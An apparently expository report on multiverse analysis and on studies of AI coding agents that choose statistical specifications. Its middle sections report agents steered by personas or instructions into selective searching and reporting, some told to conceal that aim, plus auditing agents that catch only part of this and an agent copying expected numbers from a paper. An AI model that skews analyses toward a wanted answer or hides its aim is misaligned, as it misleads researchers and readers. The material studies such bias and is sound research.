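A team can also preregister a rigged set of options. But it is hard to pad the set with favourable options before seeing the data, because the team must predict which ones will help. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, simulated selective reporting in the multiverses of 294 studies and found that the effect of a given option was inconsistent across replications. Hiding an effect is easier, because unreliable measures and small samples predictably weaken results. Preregistration therefore protects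 better against a team inflating support for its claim than against a critic making a result look fragile.

When the data already exist, it helps to separate the people who define the set from those who see the results. Gao and Xiao applied this idea to their agents. A human team could give the people who define the set a copy of the data with the treatment column shuffled. They could then find bugs and check how well the models run, without learning the effect. But they may still know from published work which options favour the claim.

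After the set is fixed, the analyst can still pick the summary. For the hurricane names, it is accurate to report either that 99% of the estimates had the predicted sign or that 2% were significant in the predicted direction. The share of estimates that support the claim also depends heavily on the significance threshold, as it did in the finance study. A plan that names the summary and threshold removes this freedom. Publishing all the estimates lets others calculate the summaries the analyst left out, although most readers will see only the one in the abstract.

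A team might also build several multiverses and report only one. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that authors might omit multiverses that don't support their conclusion, just as they might omit a failed robustness check, but give no documented case. If a team ran a separate joint test at the 5% level in each of four age groups, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the dispute over screen time, rival teams reached very different conclusions from specification curves built on the same datasets. One team could have produced both curves and published only the one it preferred. Registration would reveal the omission if the team had registered every multiverse, but an agent on a private computer need not leave any public record.

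### Opponents and independent reruns

Supporters and critics of a claim can reduce the influence of a single team by each drawing up a set and then merging the two. In the padding example, supporters might submit A with two near-copies, plus B, while critics submit B with two near-copies, plus A. The merged set has three versions of each outcome, so 12 of its 24 specifications support the claim. The share returns to 50% only because both sides padded equally. If the critics had submitted eight near-copies of B, the share would be 12 of 48, or 25%.

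Averaging the two sides' shares prevents that race, but each side then does best by submitting only specifications that favour it. The shares become 100% and 0%, and the average is 50% whatever the data show. Reporting the two sets separately, along with the specifications that both sides accept, is more useful. If the opponents disagree about causes, they may accept no specifications in common, and then merging the sets can't settle the dispute.

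Independent reanalysts start from the data instead of the authors' set. In Aczel and colleagues' study of 100 published claims, other researchers also judged whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate. Only 57% of the reanalyses matched the original effect size, even with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

With that much honest disagreement, getting a different number on a rerun is poor evidence of manipulation. The same is true of multiverses, since the two models in Gao and Xiao's ten-paper study produced very different shares for some papers. A rerun could expose manipulation if a claim's share fell from 100% to 5%, but not if a team had raised its share from 40% to 60%.

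### Searching for the claim first

All these safeguards assume that the researcher chose the claim before analyzing the data. A researcher can test many hypotheses, keep one that gives a significant result, and then run an honest multiverse on it. *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust* (Simonsohn, 2016) gives the example of a researcher with data from a spelling competition who tests for effects of gender, race, peers, the weather and two other things. If none has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The researcher then publishes a paper on weather and spelling as if that had been the original question.

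Simonsohn demonstrated the problem with the 2010 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. He searched the data until he found that people with odd identification numbers were about 11 percentage points more likely to read horoscopes than people with even ones (p < 0.01). He added a mock theory that oddness makes people act less traditionally. The finding must be false, because the survey assigned the numbers after people had the chance to read their horoscopes, and respondents never learned their numbers. Yet the estimate barely changed as he added control variables.

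The reason is that, by chance, more horoscope readers in this sample received odd numbers. That imbalance is in the data, so every specification includes it. Controlling for age or education doesn't remove it, because the numbers are almost unrelated to either. A multiverse shows how much an estimate changes when the analysis changes, but not how much it would change with a different sample of people. The search selected this hypothesis because its result was extreme in this particular sample.

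A false finding that comes from a search can look robust across specifications. Suppose there is no effect, but a search turns up a hypothesis with a z-statistic of 2.8 (p ≈ 0.005). If another specification's z-statistic has correlation ρ with this one, its expected value is 2.8ρ and its variance is 1 − ρ². The table gives the expected share of specifications that would support the false claim at a threshold of 0.05.

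| Correlation with the first specification | Expected share supported |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

Specifications that differ only in minor ways can easily have correlations of 0.9. A false claim found through a long search can therefore score far higher than a true claim whose set includes a few weak options. Such a false claim is also easy to find, because among 200 unrelated hypotheses with no effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.01 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

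The joint test doesn't catch this, because it calculates how surprising the results would be for one hypothesis chosen in advance. Registering the multiverse after the search doesn't help, and neither does an independent rerun on the same data. Simonsohn notes that robustness checks may still expose a false hypothesis if the original result came from an odd specification rather than sampling error.

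In the finance study, Gao and Xiao found that claims based on heavily reused natural experiments were no less robust on average. The database they used lists 62 papers on a single pilot of short-selling rules. Their finding doesn't rule out that researchers test outcome after outcome on the same event until one works, because a false positive found that way could still do well in its grid. When they considered all the paper characteristics together, Gao and Xiao also found that claims were less robust if their authors had written more papers on these experiments. Searching for an outcome that works could explain this, but so could other things, such as authors moving on to weaker questions after using up the best ones.

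Most papers report several outcomes, so a critic can also make a paper look bad by running the multiverse on its weakest one. Gao and Xiao guarded against this by selecting each paper's main estimate based only on how the paper presented its results, before running any alternatives.

Researchers can correct for multiple testing if they declare every hypothesis they tried. With 200 hypotheses, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so a p-value of 0.005 is 20 times too large. Rognon-Vael and Rossell propose e-values for controlling false discoveries across many combinations of outcome, treatment, subgroup and dataset. All such corrections depend on an honest count, so they can't account for 199 failed hypotheses that a researcher doesn't declare.

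New data are the best test, because a false claim has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction again. When nobody can collect new data, Simonsohn suggests testing other predictions of the same theory. If oddness makes people less traditional, those with odd numbers might also read more blogs. The new prediction has to be independent of the first when there is no effect. Visits to tarot readers would be a bad choice, because if superstitious people happened to get odd numbers, both results would appear together.

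Researchers can also check whether an effect is larger where the theory predicts it should be. Simonsohn studied how prices of used and new infant car seats on eBay responded to a safety rating from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The magazine advises against buying used seats, so a referee pointed out that the effect should be stronger for new ones, and it was.

Simonsohn concedes that researchers could run many of these extra tests and report only the ones that worked. He thinks reviewers can catch this fairly easily if they know which variables the dataset contains. That seems less reassuring now that an agent can test hundreds of predictions and then write a theory that implies the successful ones.

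A stricter method is to set aside part of the data before the search begins and use it only once, to test the winning hypothesis. This reduces statistical power, because a test on less data is more likely to miss a true effect. Someone other than the researcher should hold the withheld data, because an agent with access to all the files could test every hypothesis on both parts and report only one that passes both tests.

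## Steering the agents that choose the specifications

When agents choose the specifications, a researcher who wants a particular answer can still influence the set through the instructions they give the agents and the language model they pick. Even a researcher with no preferred answer has to pick a model, and different models tend to choose different specifications.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed for Breznau and Rinke. Each agent did the task 20 times under neutral instructions. Their estimates were broadly in line with those of 20 randomly drawn human teams, but their methods differed. Claude Code used logistic regression in 70% of its runs, and Codex never did. Claude Code's main specification included both the stock of immigrants (the foreign-born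 share of the population) and the flow (new arrivals) in the same model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. On average, 19% of a human team's estimates were significantly positive, compared with 16% in a Codex run and 4% in a Claude Code run. A set of specifications built by Claude Code alone would therefore contain very little evidence that immigration raises support for welfare, even though the instructions were neutral.

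### Asking agents for support

Bertran and colleagues, whose study the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026, varied the instructions deliberately. Their agents tested three hypotheses:

- Soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.
- AI assistance makes programmers take longer to finish coding tasks. The data came from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
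- Among Americans, those who watch more national television news hold policy views that match their stated ideology more closely.

All the agents testing the same hypothesis had the same estimand, so they could not disagree by answering different questions. The four models were two versions of Claude and two of Qwen. The table shows how many runs the auditing agent rejected under each of the five personas.

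| Persona | What the instructions conveyed | Runs rejected, all models | Runs rejected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% | 8% |
| Neutral | No view | 23% | 5% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true | 22% | 3% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Find the strongest defensible support | 53% | 41% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support, and keep this aim out of the report | 57% | 48% |

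The 3,303 runs that passed still disagreed widely. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one for television news, and 66 points higher for the programmers. Averaged over the four models, the largest difference between personas was 47 points. The rate of support also differed between models under the same persona.

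The agents produced these differences with ordinary choices that a reviewer could find in a respectable paper. On the television question, sceptical agents mostly used the survey's weights, which gave more cautious results, while strongly confirmation-seeking agents preferred simpler models without weights. On the programmer question, the strongly confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. On the referee question, sceptical agents frequently accounted for the same player appearing many times in the data, which usually widens the margin of error.

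The auditor caught some of the steering. The personas' p-values differed less after the audit, and the rejected runs contained more searching for specifications after the fact. But 43% of runs under the strongest persona passed, so someone who kept rerunning the agent would need about 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 attempts on average to get a passing report, and could use a private auditor to know when to stop.

A checklist of known choices would also miss part of the problem. Balaji and colleagues note that the team's fixed list missed about a third of the decisions, and that one of those changed a conclusion.

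### Giving agents opposite beliefs

Miao and colleagues tested whether giving agents a persona could change their results without asking them for a particular answer. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each, for a total of 160 runs. Every agent used the same model and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. After ten rounds, each agent reported one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

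On all four questions, the agents' reported findings leaned toward their personas' views. For the immigration question, the effect is the change in support for welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with pro-immigration personas reported an effect 2.0 percentage points higher, on average, than agents with anti-immigration personas. The corresponding gap between human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72% as large (calculated from unrounded figures). The gap in z-statistics was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams, so the agents' results differed far more in apparent certainty.

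The human gap is a weak benchmark because it comes from the data behind Borjas and Breznau's disputed finding of ideological bias. The groups also don't match exactly. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, whereas the agents' personas also included a preference for tougher or looser immigration laws. Neither problem affects the gap between the agents.

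To test whether the gap depended on a real relationship in the data, the team shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The personas still produced a gap of 0.8 percentage points, 40% of the gap on the real data. Selection alone can create a gap because estimates vary by chance even when there is no effect. In that case, the largest of 100 independent z-statistics is about 2.5 on average and the smallest about −2.5, so two agents that each picked the extreme they preferred would differ by about five standard errors. The actual range is narrower because specifications run on the same data give correlated estimates.

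The gap also persisted when the team replaced Claude Code with Codex. It persisted again when the team told every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a single combined welfare score, so agents choosing different estimands can't be the only cause.

Miao and colleagues describe this as the effect of belief alone, but in the immigration personas they also told the agent to approach the analysis from its stated perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. They reminded it of that perspective at the start of every round. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a repeatedly reinforced persona than of a passing mention of a researcher's opinion.

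### How the gap opened

In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. Their averages then diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its main finding. Miao and colleagues call the first part of this bias *exploration* and the second *selection*. In an invented example, if the gap is zero in round 1, 0.8 points in round 10 and 2.0 points in the reported findings, exploration accounts for 0.8 points and selection for 1.2. The split is rough, since an agent could report a specification from any round, but both parts contributed substantially on all four questions.

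The agents' notes show how exploration can go wrong without an obviously bad step. Two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona treated this as evidence for its view. The one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that other differences between countries were responsible, and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. This is a standard precaution, but taking it only when the result is unwelcome introduces bias.

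Over many rounds, such decisions produce different sets of specifications. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using immigration flows, which tended to give positive estimates, and lower odds of using stocks, which tended to give negative ones. Across all the options the team recorded, the more an option favoured positive results, the more pro-immigration agents tended to use it relative to their opponents (rank correlation 0.72).

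### Why reviewers passed both sides

An AI agent built on a different company's model reviewed the 160 reported analyses and passed 137 (86%). Balaji and colleagues credit this figure to Bertran and colleagues, but it comes from Miao and colleagues. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that agents had written them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer passed analyses on the two sides of each question at similar rates, so the disagreement did not come from one side doing worse work.

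The reviewers saw only a summary of one specification and had to decide whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. That question was reasonable but did not concern the other 99 specifications. An estimate that an agent chose because it suited the persona can be identical, including its code, to one that a researcher planned in advance.

The 86% pass rate doesn't measure how many analyses were sound as first written, because another agent had checked them and repaired faulty methods of inference before the AI review. The AI reviewer's 70% agreement with the human majority also means little by itself. If the AI reviewer passed 86% of those 40 analyses, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree about as often (0.86 × 0.775 + 0.14 × 0.225 ≈ 0.70). Miao and colleagues use a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to high pass rates and call the result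 moderate. Even so, the human verdicts are better evidence that most of the analyses were defensible.

Bertran and colleagues' auditor read full transcripts, which probably helps explain why it rejected so many confirmation-seeking runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% under the neutral persona to 48% under the strongest one. The rate hardly differed between the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic personas. Reading the transcript can reveal that an agent is openly seeking support for a hypothesis, but there is no sign that it detects the milder influence of a belief.

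### When a stated belief changes little

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result with the same immigration data. They repeated their 40 runs with an opening line saying that the analyst believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. Both agents changed their methods somewhat, but their average estimates only went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

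The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Miao and colleagues made their agents revise the analysis over ten rounds, and the gap in the first round was close to zero, as it was for Alizadeh and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and did not require ten rounds of revision. They also averaged all the estimates in a run, which leaves out the step where an agent selects one. They compared a biased agent with a neutral one instead of with an opponent, and used newer models. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

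Explicit requests have stronger effects, though not on every agent. Miao and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, including the one by Bertran's team, explicit prompts could get agents to inflate estimates as p-hackers do, while neutral or directional wording changed the results only modestly. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle wording can also nudge agents to search for specifications that confirm a result.

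In the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

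Claude Code changed its verdicts mostly by leaving out its rule for reaching them. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule from its own plan, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, only 2 of 20 did. Publishing all the estimates protects readers against this kind of steering because they can apply their own rule and ignore the agent's verdict. This helps less if the estimates themselves have shifted, as they did for Miao and colleagues.

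### What a complete log leaves out

A log of every specification lets readers detect biased selection. If an agent reports an effect of −1.2 and most of its other 99 estimates lie between −0.3 and 0.3, a reader can see that the agent picked an extreme result.

Biased exploration is harder to see because it changes which specifications are in the log. Suppose 80% of specifications using immigrant stocks give a negative estimate, but only 20% of those using flows do. One agent tries 80 specifications with stocks and 20 with flows, and the other does the reverse.

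| Agent | Stock specifications | Flow specifications | Negative estimates in its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 68% |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 32% |

Both logs are complete and accurate. If each agent reports a result from the middle of its own log, neither appears to have selected anything. A reader who notices the imbalance can give stocks and flows equal weight, which yields 50% in both cases, but reweighting can't recover an option that an agent never tried.

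The log must also cover every run. Otherwise, a researcher could start 20 agents, keep the one with the most convenient log and publish all 100 of its specifications. The 20 runs would cost about $34 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

### Possible safeguards

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, warn that agents can rapidly produce plausible analyses from which researchers select support for publishable claims. One way to test such claims is to run agents with opposing personas. Miao and colleagues do this when they map the possible analyses, and they add a neutral persona. The gap between the opposing personas' results is informative because a claim that holds up under both is harder to dismiss as a product of the prompt.

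Pooling their specifications is more questionable. The share of negative estimates is 50% when the table has equal numbers of the two agents, and 56% when it has two of the first kind for every one of the second. Somebody has to choose that ratio. Opposing personas also don't cancel a mistake that both make, such as leaving out the same confounder. It seems better to use the personas to collect options and then combine the defensible ones in a grid before any agent sees a result, as Gao and Xiao do. An option's weight then doesn't depend on how often an agent chose it, although someone still has to judge which options belong.

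Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, but the models may share some of them. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much two specifications overlap by dividing the number of decisions they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap between Claude Code and Codex was 0.55, higher than the overlap of either with the human teams (0.38 and 0.45). A second model may therefore add less variety than a second group of people would. Reviewers also cannot use the signs of steering in one model to detect it in another, because when Alizadeh and colleagues asked for supportive results, the changes in the two agents' methods were essentially uncorrelated.

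Disclosing the prompts lets other people rerun the agents and change the wording. It would have revealed every persona in these experiments. However, a researcher can try 20 harmless-looking prompts and disclose only the one that worked. Things other than the prompt can also influence an agent. In their study of reproducing published findings, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised this every time when given only the available files. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Codex's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. An auditor that reads a paper's results before building a grid, as in the finance study, could be influenced in a similar way even without a persona.

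A tighter plan leaves less room for steering the agents, but whoever writes the plan can still steer the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card project and let them deviate from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, and the remaining variation came from details the team had not documented.

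Researchers can also test the agents on data where the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose making reasonable changes to the data or the analysis to check whether an agent can tell signal from noise. For a multiverse, researchers can use shuffled data for this check. If agents with the same instructions keep finding support for a claim across many shuffled datasets, their search is biased, even if each log looks balanced. Running 20 agents on each of 50 shuffled datasets would cost about $1,680 at the price Miao and colleagues paid.

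This test detects agents that choose options based on the results, but it can miss agents that use prior knowledge of which options suit the claim. An agent might choose immigrant stocks because published studies with stocks tend to find negative effects. Shuffling the data removes that tendency, so the agent would pass the test but still bias the set of specifications on the real data. To find that kind of bias, someone has to compare the agent's options with those that independent researchers, or agents with the opposite instructions, would include.

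## Placing one reported result among the possible ones

The specifications that agents log can also help readers judge someone else's published result. If a paper reports one of thousands of defensible analyses of the same data, a reader can check whether its result is typical or extreme. Miao and colleagues measure this with the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that a specification drawn from a declared distribution gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

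Let D be the observed data, A a specification, T(D, A) its result (such as a z-statistic) and t₀ the reported result. Π is the declared distribution, which sets how likely each specification is. With A drawn from Π,

m = 2 × min{Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀]}

A reported result can be placed among the possible ones by calculating the share of specifications with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, then doubling the smaller share. Two-sided p-values use the same doubling.

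| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The data that sampling might have produced | The analysis that someone might have chosen |
| What a small value means | The result would be surprising if there were no effect | The result is unusual among the analyses in Π |

One human team in the immigration study reported a z-statistic of −12.2. If 66 of the agents' 4,392 specifications have a z-statistic of −12.2 or lower, then m = 2 × 66/4,392 ≈ 0.03, the value Miao and colleagues give. They interpret this as about 3% of the agents' analyses being at least this extreme, but only 1.5% lie in that tail. The 3% would be right if equally many specifications had a z-statistic of +12.2 or higher, which is unlikely because the agents' results lean negative.

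Miao and colleagues suggest reading the two values together. They call a small p-value with an unremarkable m-value a "robust signal", and a small p-value with a small m-value "analysis-fragile". The first label is too strong. In the gardening example, an unmeasured confounder pushed every estimate to about 0.20, so a typical result would have a tiny p-value and a large m-value even though the true effect was zero.

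### Using agents to build the distribution

Analysts could calculate an m-value from any set of specifications, including a grid. Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*, which resamples the analyses instead of resampling the data as an ordinary bootstrap does.

1. A language model reads the question and writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data independently, and the system logs every specification they try.
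3. Other agents criticise and repair the specifications, and a reviewing agent rejects those with major errors.
4. The survivors become the reference distribution, each with the same weight.
5. For any reported result, the analyst finds the share of survivors at least as far out in the same tail and doubles it.

The opposing personas are meant to produce analyses that an agent without a stated belief might never try. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of three personas, which produced the 4,392 specifications. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for every published claim about that question in those data.

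### What the immigration curve looks like

The median estimate in this agent-built curve is −0.0017, meaning that support for welfare falls by 0.17 percentage points when the immigrant share rises by one point. About 71% of the estimates are negative.

The choice of immigration measure had the largest effect on the sign of the estimate. After adjustment for the other choices, the odds ratio for a positive estimate was 0.11 for specifications using the stock of immigrants and 5.3 for those using the flow. Pooling all the countries made positive estimates more likely (1.4), while comparing each country with itself over time made them less likely (0.75). So the precaution that one pro-immigration agent took against an unwelcome negative result generally made such a result more likely.

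Miao and colleagues also trained a model to predict an estimate's sign from a description of the specification. Given a random pair of specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. The organisers of the original human study had explained very little of the variance in estimates from the teams' decisions, but they were predicting size, which is harder than predicting sign. The 92% is probably too high, because Miao and colleagues didn't keep specifications from the same agent together when they split the data into training and test sets, so near-copies could end up in both.

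The central 95% of the estimates, which Miao and colleagues call the Agentic Bootstrap interval, spans 0.040. The 95% confidence interval for a single specification averages 0.014 in width, so the choice of analysis seems to matter about 2.8 times as much as sampling error. The wider interval also includes some sampling error, because estimates from different subsamples would differ somewhat even if every specification had the same expected result. If the distributions were roughly normal and this noise were independent across specifications, it would account for about 1/2.8² ≈ 13% of the variance, and removing it would lower the ratio only to about 2.6.

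A bigger problem is that the curve combines estimates of different quantities, which was Engzell's objection to the human study. A one-point rise in the share of residents born abroad is different from one extra arrival per hundred residents in a year. Some of the interval's width therefore comes from differences between the questions rather than uncertainty about one answer. A reader judging a paper about immigrant stocks and pensions would do better to compare it only with specifications about stocks and pensions.

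### Human results against the agents' distribution

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams they classed as pro- or anti-immigration. The central 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and a human result has an m-value below 0.05 if its z-statistic falls outside that range. If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' distribution, about 5% (45 of 897) would have fallen outside it, but 13.5% (about 121) did. The share with an m-value below 0.01 was 1.8%, compared with the 1% expected from random draws.

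Of the human analyses that were statistically significant, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. The human rate is 2.4 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Comparing it with 5% instead would overstate the ratio as eight, because significant results are by definition far from zero and so more likely to be in the tails, whoever produced them.

This second comparison adds little to the first. Every z-statistic outside −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, so about 5/16.7 ≈ 30% of the agents' specifications were significant, compared with 13.5/40 ≈ 34% for the human teams. The two groups found significant results about equally often, but very large z-statistics were more common among the human results.

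Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also reflect differences in how the analyses were checked and modelled. The agents' specifications had been repaired and reviewed, including repairs to the standard errors. The only filter Miao and colleagues describe for the human analyses, beyond the team's stance, is that the z-statistic had to be finite. The data cover about 150,000 people but only 46 countries, and immigration varies by country, so an analysis that treats those people as independent can easily produce a very large z-statistic without anyone having searched for it. About 20% of the human analyses also used a type of model that the agents never used.

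The original study's design could also have hidden some selection. Borjas and Breznau point out that every team began by reproducing a published null result, which may have kept many later estimates near zero.

The statistical evidence for the difference is also weaker than it looks. The p-values are around 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ for the two camps, but the test assumes that the 897 analyses are independent. Each team contributed 21 analyses on average, and a team that makes an unusual choice will often repeat it.

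### Agreement between two agent systems

Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex instead of Claude Code. The two sets of m-values for the human analyses had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of the analyses the two m-values were on the same side of 0.05.

The rank correlation is limited evidence of agreement, because two reference distributions can rank results identically and still give very different m-values. Suppose both are normal with the same centre, but one is twice as wide. They put every human result in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But a result three of the narrow distribution's standard deviations from the centre has an m-value of 0.003 in that distribution and 0.13 in the wide one.

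The agreement on which results to flag is more informative, but it also needs to be compared with chance. If each system flagged 13.5% of the analyses at random, the two would agree about 77% of the time. They agree on 93% and disagree on about 63 of the 897 analyses. If they flag equal numbers, each would pass about a quarter of the results the other flags.

Agent systems can also differ more than this, as they did in the neutral runs by Alizadeh and colleagues. Consider a paper that reports a positive effect which only just reaches significance:

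| Reference distribution | Significantly positive estimates | m-value of a barely significant positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| Codex | 15.8% | 0.32 |
| 20 human teams | 19.4% | 0.39 |

The same result looks rather unusual against Claude Code's analyses and ordinary against the others.

### Who chooses the distribution

Anyone who chooses the personas also influences the m-value. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona. This could shift the reference distribution towards negative estimates and make a negative result look less extreme, even though the data and the reported analysis are the same.

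With three personas, 1.5% of the specifications are at least as negative as the team's z-statistic of −12.2. If a fourth persona contributed as many specifications as each of the others, and 10% of them were that negative, the share would become (3 × 1.5% + 10%)/4 ≈ 3.6%, and the m-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.07. A critic could just as easily lower the m-value by adding another pro-immigration persona.

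Miao and colleagues define the m-value relative to a declared distribution, and they acknowledge that it varies with the agent system, the personas and the prompts, and that repeated runs may give different numbers. Their remedy is to fix the protocol and report it with the m-value. This shows readers what the comparison was, but it doesn't stop an analyst from trying several protocols before fixing one. A stronger safeguard would be to have someone who hasn't seen the reported result choose the distribution, or to have the analyst report how the m-value changes under several reasonable distributions.

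The prompt's instructions also affect the distribution. Miao and colleagues told every agent to vary seven things: the outcome, the immigration measure, the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the controls. Balaji and colleagues object that such fixed lists can miss real choices and so understate the uncertainty. The instructions could also overstate it, because Miao and colleagues asked for everything from models without controls to models with as many as possible. An agent following these instructions will try specifications it would never have reported, whereas the human teams chose which results to submit.

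### Specifications that come in batches

The standard error of an estimated m-value is about 2√(q(1 − q)/K), where q is the share in the smaller tail and K is the number of independent specifications. Specifications from the same run are not independent, so counting all of them makes the estimate look more precise than it is. For an m-value of 0.03 (q = 0.015), the standard error would be 0.004 if all 4,392 specifications were independent, but about 0.010 if they were equivalent to 540 independent ones, the earlier illustrative figure.

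Even that may be too small for the tails, where unusual results can cluster. Each run tried 100 specifications, so one agent could have supplied all 66 of those beyond −12.2. To account for this, Miao and colleagues resample whole runs when they calculate uncertainty intervals. If one of the 60 runs did supply all 66, about 36% of the resamples, or (1 − 1/60)⁶⁰, would omit it and have an m-value of zero. The interval would then correctly show that the m-value depends on a single agent's behaviour, but it would not correct a bias that most of the agents share.

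### Unusual results can be right

A small m-value may belong to the best analysis in the set. Suppose a real effect exists and the analysis involves six choices, each with a better and a worse option. If each worse option weakens the result, the specification with all six better options has the largest z-statistic of the 64. Ignoring sampling error, its m-value is 2/64 ≈ 0.03, so a reader who treats small m-values as suspicious would flag the best analysis.

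The review step doesn't prevent this. Reviewers had instructions to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend as one reasonable way to answer the question, even if they themselves would have chosen another, and not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the survey would share. These rules are sensible for finding out which analyses could get published, but they let in many mediocre specifications, and no analysis fails for omitting a confounder that nobody measured.

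Some evidence from the immigration study suggests that the most pro- and anti-immigration teams used weaker methods. Other participants rated each team's modelling strategy without knowing whose it was, and gave these teams lower scores than the moderates. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, report that the lower-rated models helped produce the differences between the two camps. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that those differences are robust. Peer ratings may also reward convention, so they can't establish whether any particular result in the tail is wrong.

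For an individual paper, a small m-value is weak evidence of selective reporting. Even if everyone chose a specification at random from Π, 5% of the results would have an m-value below 0.05, which would account for about 45 of the 121 human analyses below that threshold. Selective reporting can also go undetected. If a researcher tries 20 specifications drawn independently from Π and reports the most positive result, there is only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that its m-value is below 0.05.

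### Searches that every agent makes

Gunsilius and colleagues also warn that newer agents may no longer respond to personas. They repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, and got much the same result. Among agents whose work passed review, 13 of the 18 with the anti-immigration persona reported significant negative effects, and 9 of the 19 with the pro-immigration persona reported significant positive ones. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. If personas no longer make the agents' results vary, the reference distribution will mostly reflect how one model tends to analyze data.

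In the process, they found errors in the data file that Miao and colleagues had published, including respondents assigned to the wrong country. They got similar results from the faulty file and a corrected one, and suspect that Miao's team introduced the errors when preparing the file for release. They also found that the paper's figure shows a gap in z-statistics of about 4.2 between the two personas, while its text gives 5.7. Their check covered the persona experiment, not the 897 human analyses.

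An agent that ignores its persona can still search for a good result. Gunsilius and colleagues had a fictional pro-immigration think tank ask GPT-6-Luna for the "most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on all six welfare questions and chose support for the unemployed because it had the clearest estimate. That estimate was negative (z = −2.63, p = 0.0123), which went against the think tank's interest.

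The m-value for this result comes from 811 analyses collected in 60 runs, 20 each for the pro-immigration team, an anti-immigration team and a nonpartisan one. About 12% of the analyses had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, which gives an m-value of 0.23 (or 0.25 if every run counts equally). The result looks ordinary because most agents searched in the same way. 13 of 20 agents with the pro-immigration request and 11 of 20 with the anti-immigration one led with the same analysis.

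Gunsilius and colleagues detect the search by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the data. For the immigration example, they drew random subsets of 16 of the 46 countries and ran the agent's original code on each. They classed a subset as favourable if the p-value was 0.0123 or lower, then ran a fresh agent on each of 500 favourable subsets and 500 others. The agents chose the original analysis in 79 of the favourable subsets (15.8%) and 32 of the others (6.4%).

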